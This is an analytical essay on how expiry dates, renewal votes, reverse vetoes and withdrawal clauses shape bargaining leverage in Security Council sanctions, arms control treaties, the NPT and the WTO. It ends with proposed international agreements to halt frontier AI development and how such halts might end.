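UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of eight experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. The Security Council renewed the mandate each year from 2010 to 2023. In 2024 Russia used the panel's renewal to ask for an expiry clause on the sanctions themselves, which would have required the Council to renew them annually. Russia could then have ended the sanctions by vetoing a renewal.

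The United States, as penholder, held three rounds of talks and circulated several drafts. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the final draft left out the annual renewal but said the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025. It kept the panel's midterm report, which China had wanted to abolish, but made it confidential. It also included China's proposal that the sanctions committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90. Russia vetoed this draft on 28 March 2024. China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour.

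Russia told the Council that the sanctions no longer reflected the situation and were a heavy burden on North Korea's population. Several other members linked the veto to Russia's alleged purchases of North Korean arms. Ungar (2024) argues in *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* that Russia wanted partly to pre-empt criticism of its use of those weapons in Ukraine and partly to show support for Pyongyang. If so, Russia gained from the panel's closure whatever happened to its proposal, and it may have asked for annual renewal expecting a refusal.

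The panel closed at the end of April, and the concessions in the draft lapsed with it, but the sanctions stayed in force. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reported that the United States began looking for another way to monitor them. In October 2024, the United States and ten other governments set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The team can publish findings but does not report to the Council with the UN's authority, so it only partly replaces the panel.

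A year earlier, in 2023, the Council's African members and the United Arab Emirates had made the same request about the sanctions on Sudan, which had no end date, and persuaded the other members to add one.

### New START

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, and the United States and Russia both had to agree to extend it. In 2020 the Trump administration withheld its agreement. It wanted limits on all nuclear warheads (including short-range ones, which the treaty did not cover), stricter verification and China's participation in arms control. Russia was willing to extend the treaty for five years without conditions. In October it offered to freeze its total number of warheads for one year in return for a one-year extension, but the two governments could not agree on how to define or verify the freeze.

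President Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and accepted a five-year extension with no conditions. It took effect two days before the treaty would have expired. A year of American pressure had produced one Russian offer, which neither side carried out. Part of the American demand was for limits on Chinese weapons, which only China could agree to. The United States would also have lost information about Russia's arsenal if the treaty had lapsed. With an American election in November 2020, Russia had good reason to wait for a president who would ask for less.

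Russia later tried to pressure Washington partway through the agreement's term. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and delivery systems, but without inspections neither could easily confirm the other's compliance. In 2024 Russia was still refusing further talks, again because of Ukraine. A party willing to stop meeting its obligations can thus also use an agreement as leverage on other issues years before it expires.

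New START expired in February 2026. The parties had already used all the extra years it allowed, so they had no renewal left to bargain over, and keeping the limits legally binding would have required a new agreement.

### The moratorium on digital customs duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. Since then they have had to decide at successive ministerial conferences whether to extend this moratorium. The WTO takes such decisions by consensus, so any of its more than 160 members can block an extension. India and South Africa have been the most persistent critics, arguing that the moratorium costs developing countries tariff revenue.

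For most of the moratorium's history, critics obtained little beyond further discussion and another short term. One reason is that a second moratorium usually came up for renewal at the same time. It bars governments from bringing complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement against measures that break no rule. Many developing countries want to keep that protection, and the United States has wanted to end it. Each side therefore needed the other's consent, and ministers generally renewed both. By the reasoning of the earlier worked example, when two parties would lose about equally from a lapse, neither has to offer the other a concession to renew.

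The threat of a lapse was also weaker than it sounds, because governments may impose duties when a moratorium ends but do not have to. The 1999 conference in Seattle collapsed without renewing the moratorium, but members continued to charge no duties, and ministers restored it in 2001. In contrast, the UN's convoys into Syria stopped as soon as their mandate ended.

In 2024 ministers extended the moratorium until their next conference, planned for Cameroon in 2026, or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and stated explicitly that it would then expire. This gave opponents a firmer date to bargain over than they had in Seattle.

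### How often permanent members block renewals

The Security Council offers the best evidence of how often states use renewal dates as leverage, because it renews dozens of measures a year and publishes every vote. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 30 drafts that permanent members vetoed between 1990 and 2014 and 37 more between 2015 and 2024. Fourteen of those 67 drafts would have renewed an existing mandate or sanctions measure.

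| Year | Vetoing state | Measure up for renewal | Drafts vetoed | Demand or objection | About the measure itself? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | China | Border force in Macedonia | 1 | Macedonia should drop Taiwan | No | Force ended |
| 2002 | United States | Police mission in Bosnia | 1 | ICC immunity for peacekeepers | No | One-year exemption; mission renewed |
| 2009 | Russia | Observers in Georgia | 1 | Wording that treated Abkhazia as part of Georgia | Yes | Mission ended |
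| 2017 | Russia | Inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria | 3 | The inquiry's methods and findings | Yes | Inquiry ended |
| 2018 | Russia | Sanctions on Yemen | 1 | Criticism of Iran | Partly | Renewed the same day without it |
| 2019–23 | Russia, three times with China | Cross-border aid to Syria | 5 | Fewer crossings and shorter terms | Yes | Reduced, then ended |
| 2023 | Russia | Sanctions on Mali | 1 | The expert panel should close | Yes | Sanctions and panel ended |
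| 2024 | Russia | North Korea expert panel | 1 | Sanctions should need annual renewal | Partly | Panel ended; sanctions stayed |

The Syrian case is the only one in this list in which one state cut back a measure at several renewals before ending it. More often, the first dispute to reach a veto ended the measure. Clearly unrelated demands are also uncommon, with two cases in 35 years, and only the American one produced a prompt concession. Vetoes in 2025 added no cases, since they concerned the war in Gaza and amendments to a resolution on Ukraine.

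The Council adopted roughly 2,100 resolutions from 1990 to 2024. Assuming, without a count, that a third to a half of them were renewals, permanent members vetoed between 1 and 2 percent of the renewals put to a vote. The rate has risen, with eleven of the fourteen vetoed drafts falling in the last ten years of the period. The Council adopted about 570 resolutions in that decade, and if half were renewals, the veto rate was close to 4 percent. Russia cast a veto on all eleven drafts.

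These figures are much lower than the well-known cases suggest, and most renewals pass without a hold-up. Diplomats and scholars write about Bosnia and Macedonia because something went wrong there. Few people write about the UN observer force on the Golan Heights, which has run on six-month mandates since 1974 without a permanent member ever vetoing a renewal. Even the measures in the table mostly had long quiet periods before their disputes.

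### What the veto count leaves out

A count of vetoes, by contrast, leaves out threats that work, because the penholder changes the text, the Council adopts it and the record shows an ordinary renewal. Ungar reports that in 2023 Russia privately threatened to veto the renewal of sanctions on the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab unless Britain deleted a brief reference to Eritrea. That wording had appeared every year since 2009 without strong Russian objection, but Russia changed its mind after Eritrea began siding with it in General Assembly votes on Ukraine. This is a clear case of linkage, but it is missing from the table because the Council renewed the sanctions without a veto.

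Security Council Report calls the threat of a veto a "hidden" or "pocket" veto. Written records exist only if someone circulates a draft as a Council document, and members usually do that only when they expect it to pass. Outsiders sometimes learn of explicit threats from diplomats, but implicit threats are harder to establish. A penholder who knows what Russia or the United States will reject may leave it out of the first draft. Nobody can say how many renewals these threats have weakened, because there is no systematic record of them. Security Council Report proposed in 2026 that a think tank or university should compile one.

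An ordinary count can miss renewals secured through concessions, as the North Korea draft suggests. Before the vote, the United States had offered a review of the sanctions, a confidential report and less frequent meetings. If Russia had accepted those terms, the renewal would have looked routine.

A state without a veto can also have leverage when votes are scarce. In May 2024 the Council renewed its sanctions on Libya and its arms embargo on South Sudan with nine votes each, the minimum. Either resolution would have failed if it had lost one supporter, so each supporter could have asked for something in return for its vote. Ungar expected that such renewals would force Western governments to compromise more as the elected members changed. She also reads the growing number of abstentions as a warning that a measure may fail later unless its supporters modify it.

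Not every change to a text is a concession made under threat, however. In 2022 the Council stopped requiring notification to the UN when the Congolese armed forces moved weapons around the country. African members had pressed for this, with support from China and Russia, and some members may have come to agree with them. Counting every diluted renewal would therefore overstate how often leverage is used, while counting only vetoes understates it. A fair count would include only changes that supporters opposed on their merits but accepted to save the renewal. Ungar describes outright vetoes of sanctions renewals as unusual and quieter ways of weakening them as the norm, so this count would probably be several times the number of vetoes, though that is a judgement rather than a measurement.

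Even a low risk of veto per renewal adds up when renewals are frequent. If each renewal had a 2 percent chance of meeting a veto, a measure renewed every six months would have about a 33 percent chance of meeting at least one within ten years. A measure renewed every five years would have about a 4 percent chance. In practice the risk varies more, because vetoes cluster where a permanent member has an ally to protect or a grievance to pursue. The Golan force has been renewed a hundred times, while the aid mandate for Syria met a veto at four of its last seven renewals.

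## Who holds the leverage when there is no expiry date?

A measure with no expiry date doesn't need to be renewed, so no state can ask for a concession in return for renewal. But ending the measure may require a joint decision, and any state whose consent is needed can then keep it in force or ask for something in return for letting it end.

### The reverse veto

In 1993, the legal scholar David Caron described how this problem arises in the Security Council and called it the reverse veto. A reverse veto stops the Council from ending or changing something it has already started, whereas an ordinary veto stops it from starting something.

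If the Council imposes a trade embargo with no end date, UN members must apply it until the Council decides otherwise. Ending the embargo takes nine votes and no veto, just as imposing it did. Because the embargo continues by default, a permanent member that likes it can keep it by vetoing any attempt to end it, even if the other fourteen members want it lifted.

The default also determines who pays whom. Suppose two permanent members, A and R, disagree about an embargo, and that R would gain 10 from ending it while A would lose 2. If the embargo lapses unless the Council renews it, R vetoes the renewal and pays nothing. If it has no end date, R needs A's consent to end it. Ending it creates a net gain of 8, and if they split this equally, R pays A 6. Now suppose that A would lose 12 instead. R cannot offer enough, so an embargo without an end date continues. One with an end date could continue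 too, but with the gain again split equally, A would pay R 11 for the renewal.

France used a reverse veto as leverage in 2003. UN sanctions on Libya over the bombings of two airliners, Pan Am 103 over Scotland and UTA 772 over Niger, had no end date. Britain proposed lifting them that August, after Libya agreed to pay up to 10 million dollars for each Pan Am victim. The families of the UTA victims had received far less, and France threatened to veto the proposal unless Libya paid them more. Part of the Pan Am money would be paid only if the sanctions were lifted, so those families had to wait too. On 11 September Libya reached an outline agreement with the UTA families, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions the next day, with France abstaining. Libya eventually paid 1 million dollars for each of the 170 UTA victims.

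### Nearly thirteen years of sanctions on Iraq

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. Under Resolution 687, adopted after the war in April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. Before easing the ban on sales to Iraq, the Council would also consider the government's wider conduct, including its compliance with other resolutions.

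According to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995), the vague wording allowed each permanent member to decide for itself what Iraq still had to do, and to refuse to ease the sanctions until Iraq did it. Some members counted a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own population among the conditions, although that resolution contained no precise criteria for compliance. The Council reviewed the sanctions every sixty days, but they stayed in place if members disagreed.

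In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that the sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons of mass destruction. This probably prolonged the sanctions and made them less effective, because a government has little reason to prove it has complied if it expects a veto on ending the sanctions whatever it does.

The sanctions' long-term effects on Iraqis included malnutrition, deaths from inadequate medical care and the disappearance of the middle class. Gordon (2024) lists the reverse veto among the procedures that made the sanctions so damaging, along with the rule that the Council's sanctions committee had to act by consensus and the holds that members placed on individual contracts. Unlike the sanctions, the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, needed regular renewal because the Council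 authorised it for 180 days at a time.

After the American-led invasion in 2003, the United States wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could sell oil freely. Russia had argued for years that they should end, but now said the Council first needed to be certain about Iraq's weapons. Russia could now use the reverse veto to block an end to the sanctions, as the United States had before. In May the Council lifted most of them in a resolution that gave the oil-for-food programme, under which Russian firms held large contracts, six more months to wind up.

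### The turn to time limits

Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, argues that the experience of sanctioning Iraq led the UN Security Council to stop imposing sanctions without time limits. The first sanctions with a time limit were the arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war in May 2000. In paragraph 16 of Resolution 1298, the Council limited the embargo to twelve months, after which it would decide whether the two governments had complied. They made peace, and the embargo expired in May 2001, as Arms Control Today's *UN Lifts Arms Embargo on Ethiopia, Eritrea* reported. Because the embargo could end without a vote, no permanent member could use its veto to keep it in place. Later in 2000 the Council also set time limits when it banned diamonds from Sierra Leone and tightened sanctions on the Taliban.

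The permanent members never agreed on a general rule about time limits for sanctions. *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon, 2014) describes a working group that spent more than two years on the question and reported in December 2003 that it was stuck. Many members wanted every sanction to have a time limit, while others wanted sanctions to stay until the target changed its behaviour. The United States and Britain feared that a government under time-limited sanctions would expect to get away with doing less. China, France and Russia answered that the Council could always extend them, which assumes that no permanent member would block the extension. According to a study that Boon cites, opponents of time limits worried about the threat of a veto at every renewal.

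By 2014 a twelve-month limit had become the most common for the Council's sanctions, so Oette was right about the direction of change. The Council usually set a time limit on sanctions meant to manage a conflict, including the embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which Boon wrongly lists as indefinite. It tended not to set one on sanctions against terrorism and the spread of weapons, so some sanctions still had no expiry date, such as those on North Korea, which began in 2006.

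An end date does not guarantee that sanctions end on time. Boon notes that the Council renewed its sanctions on Liberia in December 2013, although most observers thought they had already achieved their original aims. Diplomats were in no hurry, and no permanent member cared enough to object. Where members do object, time limits have caused the difficulty that Washington and London feared. Ungar judged that the arms embargoes on South Sudan and Libya were particularly at risk when they came up for renewal in May 2025. The Council renewed the South Sudan embargo, again with only nine votes.

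The Security Council has almost always either set an end date for its measures or left the end date unspecified. One exception is the 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Galbraith (2021) explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that any one of seven states could end that resolution's main provisions.

### The UN mission in Kosovo

In June 1999, after NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, the UN Security Council put Kosovo under UN administration in Resolution 1244, while reaffirming Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The resolution set up a civilian mission and a NATO-led force for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". This resembles tacit renewal, except that one member's objection cannot stop it. The Council has to vote to end the mission, and any permanent member can veto that.

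Western governments had reason to avoid renewal votes, since China had used its veto four months earlier to end the border force in neighbouring Macedonia. Whatever their motive, the clause prevented Russia and China from ending the mission by vetoing its renewal when NATO members were its main supporters.

Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. The United States, Britain and France recognised it, but Russia and China did not. The UN mission in Kosovo then became valuable to Serbia and Russia in a new way, because the resolution that created it still treats Kosovo's final status as unsettled. The United States has argued for years that the mission has done its work and should close. Russia can veto its closure, because a clause in the resolution keeps the mission running until the Security Council votes to end it. The same clause once protected the mission from a Russian veto, and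 its drafters could not have known in 1999 that Russia would later be the permanent member that most wanted to keep the mission.

Russia's power is limited, though. In 2008 the Secretary-General reorganised the mission without a new resolution. A European Union mission took over much of the work on policing and justice, and the UN mission's staff fell from several thousand to a few hundred. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, sets the UN mission's budget. A state with a reverse veto can keep a mandate in force, but it cannot make other states pay for much activity under it.

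If the Council had used the Kosovo wording for aid to Syria in 2014, Russia could not have closed any crossings by refusing to renew the mandate. Britain, France and the United States could each have kept all four crossings open, provided Russia had let such a mandate pass.

### The promises of 1995

When its parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, it became harder to end than any Security Council measure. The treaty has no termination procedure, and under the general law of treaties the parties could end it only by unanimous consent. The nuclear powers no longer needed anyone's vote to keep other states bound by their promises not to build nuclear weapons. In return for permanence, the non-nuclear states had received promises on a test ban, disarmament and the Middle East.

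The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on schedule in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. 44 named states with nuclear reactors must all ratify it first, so any one of them can hold it up. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, the nuclear powers have generally observed voluntary moratoriums on test explosions since 1996, although the United States alleges that China carried out a test in 2020.

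The record on disarmament is mixed. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1995 and has about 12,000 now, mostly because the United States and Russia retired weapons left over from the Cold War. The promised talks on ending the production of bomb material have never properly started. They fall to the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and Pakistan has long blocked them. New START has expired, so the two largest arsenals no longer have agreed limits, and China is building up its own forces.

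The Middle East promise has produced the least. In 2010 the NPT's parties agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The organisers postponed it, and it never took place. Since 2019 states in the region have held yearly meetings on the subject at the UN, but Israel has not attended them or joined the treaty.

### The review conferences

The five-yearly review conferences were supposed to hold governments to these promises. They adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block one.

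| Year | Final document | Main content or dispute | Who blocked consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreed | Thirteen disarmament steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals | Nobody |
| 2005 | None | Whether to reaffirm the promises of 2000; criticism of Iran | No single state; mainly the United States, Egypt and Iran |
| 2010 | Agreed | A 64-point action plan; a conference on the Middle East by 2012 | Nobody |
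| 2015 | None | A deadline for the Middle East conference | The United States, with Britain and Canada |
| 2022 | None | The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupied | Russia |
| 2026 | None | Wording on Iran's nuclear programme | The United States and Iran disagreed; the president put no text to a decision |

In 2005 the delegates spent more than two of their four weeks arguing over the agenda and never came close to a final text. The George W. Bush administration did not want to treat the promises of 2000 as the starting point, Egypt insisted on them, and Iran resisted criticism of its own programme.

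The 2026 conference came closer. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that by the last day the draft had shrunk from thirteen pages to eight. One paragraph said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran, which Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

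The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then decided not to put the text forward. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that putting it forward would have forced an objector to block it in public. No government therefore had to take the blame for publicly blocking it, but the American delegate still accused Iran of holding the other parties "hostage".

Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which slightly oversimplifies what happened in 2026. Viet told reporters that it would not be accurate to say that everything except one paragraph was agreed (United Nations, *UN / Nuclear Weapons Non-Proliferation*).

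Nuclear powers were central to all three failures. The stronger review process was meant to give the other parties leverage over them, but none of the conferences broke down because a non-nuclear state refused to accept slow progress on disarmament.

### What a blocked document costs

When a review conference fails, every party keeps the same obligations as before, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, pointed out after the 2026 conference (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). A state that blocks a document takes away only what the document would have added, so the others won't concede more than those additions are worth to them.

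The 2026 document would have added little. It reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, and its most practical new element was a discussion of the nuclear powers' reports on their own conduct at the next conference, in 2031. The United States proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process by adopting them separately. Russia and China opposed this, with China arguing that nobody should pick out one part of a package, and the proposal also failed.

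The consensus rule also tends to favour the nuclear powers, because they need a final document less than the states that want new promises from them. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers worked together in 2026 to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Two other paragraphs, on North Korea and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, were also removed, apparently because Russia objected. Russia therefore got changes to the text without openly blocking anything, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can with a hidden veto.

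The other parties had some leverage. The United States also tried to remove the draft's support for the test-ban treaty, but a large majority kept it in. Threatening to reject the whole document, however, would have put little pressure on the nuclear powers. Russia's foreign ministry said in June that it did not regard the lack of a document as a tragedy (РИА Новости, *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО*, 2026).

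Elbahtimy thinks this attitude is mistaken. He argues that a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and its parties' continued investment in it, and that three failures in a row, which had never happened before, leave it weaker. He is probably right about the long run. But a slow loss of authority is a poor bargaining threat because it has no date, harms every party, and would hurt the non-nuclear states at least as much as the governments they want to influence.

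### Did permanence cost the non-nuclear states their leverage?

On one reading, the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage over disarmament in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. The test-ban concessions came as the extension date approached, but later promises came with no date on which the parties could punish a failure to keep them. By 2005 Washington was backing away from what it had accepted in 2000. The first draft in 2026 stated that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but negotiators dropped that sentence.

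The opposing view is that the non-nuclear states never had much leverage to give away, because a lapse would have left them facing new nuclear powers without an arsenal of their own. The United States or Russia would also dislike such a world, but they would have thousands of warheads. If a lapse would harm the non-nuclear states by 10 units and the nuclear powers by 6, splitting the benefit of keeping the treaty equally would require the non-nuclear states to make concessions worth 2 to the nuclear powers.

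The years before 1995 give some support to this second view. The treaty had an end date then, yet the superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Two of the four review conferences before permanence agreed on a final document (those in 1980 and 1990 failed), compared with two of the six after it. These numbers are too small to show that permanence made much difference, and the largest cuts in warheads followed the end of the Cold War, which had little to do with Article X.

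The 1995 extension date still gave non-nuclear governments some leverage over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could threaten to vote for a series of fixed extension periods, which would have kept the treaty alive and brought another decision later, so they did not need to threaten a lapse. Such a vote would have done them little harm, which made the threat believable. Washington wanted a permanent treaty enough to make concessions for it.

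Permanence therefore seems to have deprived the non-nuclear states of real but modest leverage, which they could have used about once every 25 years. With it, they might have obtained firmer security assurances or a deadline for talks on bomb material. It is hard to believe that they could have obtained disarmament, because no nuclear power would give up its arsenal to avoid a vote a generation later.

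The frustrated states' next step also suggests that they valued the NPT too much to endanger it. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright for its members. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the new treaty's supporters have stayed in the NPT. If the NPT had still faced a renewal date, the new treaty might have made a threat to let the NPT lapse slightly more credible than it was in 1995, because members of the new treaty would still be forbidden to build nuclear weapons. But many of them worry about neighbours that have not joined, and the new treaty would not bind those neighbours if the NPT ended.

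### The right to withdraw

Making the treaty permanent did not change its withdrawal clause. Under Article X.1, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave three months' notice in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. The notice period worked like an expiry date that applied to one member. The United States opened direct talks, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in exchange for assurances against the use of force and further talks. Under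 an agreement in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the construction of two modern power reactors and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year.

By giving notice of withdrawal, North Korea on its own obtained more than most non-aligned governments gained from the extension in 1995. The notice was only part of the reason for the offer, because North Korea could also have made bombs while remaining a member. But leaving would have ended its duty to admit inspectors, and the notice gave the other governments a deadline.

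The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other parties disputed this, and they have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a member. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

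The treaty stayed in force for everyone else, which makes withdrawal a poor lever for states that want disarmament. If Mexico or Ireland left in protest, the nuclear powers would keep almost everything they value in the treaty, while the departing state would make its neighbours nervous and might lose access to civilian nuclear technology. The non-aligned states could do more damage by leaving together, but each would have to face those consequences, and any that stayed would weaken the threat.

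Threatening to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is more useful to a government that others suspect of wanting nuclear weapons, because they fear its departure. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said in January 2020 that his country would leave if European governments took its nuclear programme to the Security Council. Iran was still a party when the 2026 review conference met.

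## How long would the proposed AI halts last, and who could end them?

An AI halt would mainly limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system. Its advocates want to delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. They fear people would lose control of such a system and that it might cause human extinction. A halt could also reduce other dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons and mass unemployment. One country could not achieve this delay alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

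No AI halt is in force, and the two leading AI powers have so far agreed only to talk. After a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose *Summary* of their draft lists secure channels between officials as an early step towards a halt. The next steps can take years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first capped their nuclear missile launchers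 in 1972.

### A permanent agreement that is costly to leave

The fifteen-article draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Some existing models exceed this limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as much. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Owners would have to move groups of AI chips into monitored facilities if they exceeded the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Governments would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train.

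The agreement would have unlimited duration, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it later. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions might include several years of success in safety research, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse, but the agreement's article on duration mentions none of these.

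Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. The Council could amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties, who could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The United States and China could presumably end the halt together, but neither could end it for everyone without the other's consent. The argument that leaders can always shorten a long halt therefore holds only if both governments want to shorten it.

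The withdrawal clause copies the NPT's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests, but it requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing state must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Other states could still act against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but the draft also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues say that these exit terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find, and concede that the threat of sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the NPT to build nuclear weapons.

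These terms would probably bind Canada or Brazil more firmly than the United States or China. The draft does not remove a Council member that gives notice of withdrawal, so a departing China could veto every proposed destination for its chips. It would then have to destroy them or break the agreement. Which it chose would depend mostly on how far the United States was willing to go in response. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft to keep its deterrents minimal.

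### Thirty-day limits inside a permanent agreement

The agreement would never expire, but some decisions made under it would. A technical body under a Director-General would run the halt from day to day. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the computing limits, the size at which chip clusters must be monitored, or the boundaries of banned research. Such a change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

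Suppose researchers discover a way to train the same system with a tenth of the computation, and the Director-General responds by lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. After thirty days the old limit returns unless the United States and China have both approved the new one. This creates a small renewal point inside a permanent agreement, because either government can make the change lapse by doing nothing. Routine technical changes seem to work the other way round, since the technical body can make them subject to a veto, so that they stand if both governments stay silent.

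The thirty-day rule may matter more than it seems to, because a fixed computing limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If this continued for ten years, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, far below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. The ban on research is supposed to prevent this. If it only slows progress, both governments will have to keep accepting lower limits. Even a formally permanent halt could therefore need their regular consent to remain effective.

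The Director-General's appointment by the Council also expires after four years and can be renewed once, so each government can block a candidate at least every four years. The draft does not specify who would run the technical body if the governments could not agree.

### An end after five years

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on computing but focuses on how it should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, and that no party can switch off another's AI development by technical means. The parties would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

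Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could jointly extend the halt by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

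Finke would leave the conditions for relaxing the limits until later, mainly because nobody can yet specify them well. Finke considers several candidates, including a verdict from a council of experts, a test in which paid attackers fail to make a system produce harmful output, and a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain. None seems sufficient to Finke. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a partial precedent, because its parties committed to research before they accepted binding limits. AI is moving much faster than ozone depletion did, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions.

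Finke also wants governments to approve the conditions, because an organisation acting alone might set them too loosely or too strictly. Approval appears to require every party's consent, which would give China and each of NATO's 32 members a veto. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of parties whose agreement would be enough.

The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a system at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a party that had to wait much longer before leaving might lose its lead. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of roughly this length or shorter.

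Finke's four-month notice period protects the departing state, which wouldn't have to surrender anything and so could start a larger training run as soon as the four months were over. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the period at twelve months to protect the remaining states, giving them time to see the departing state's chips removed or destroyed.

If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That 1922 treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers and could not end before the last day of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all five at the earliest date it allowed. The lack of an early exit may have helped hold the treaty together, but only during the fixed period.

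### Two worries about a fixed date

Finke sees clear advantages in a fixed end date. Everyone can tell when it has arrived, many treaties have one, and it can serve as a placeholder while governments work out something better.

One of Finke's two worries is that developers who are confident the halt will not be renewed could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development. They could stockpile chips, for example, and make several years' worth of progress soon after the halt ended. Finke thinks the parties might have to tighten the limits to compensate, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The preparations could also make renewal less likely, since companies that had paid for them would lose money if the halt continued.

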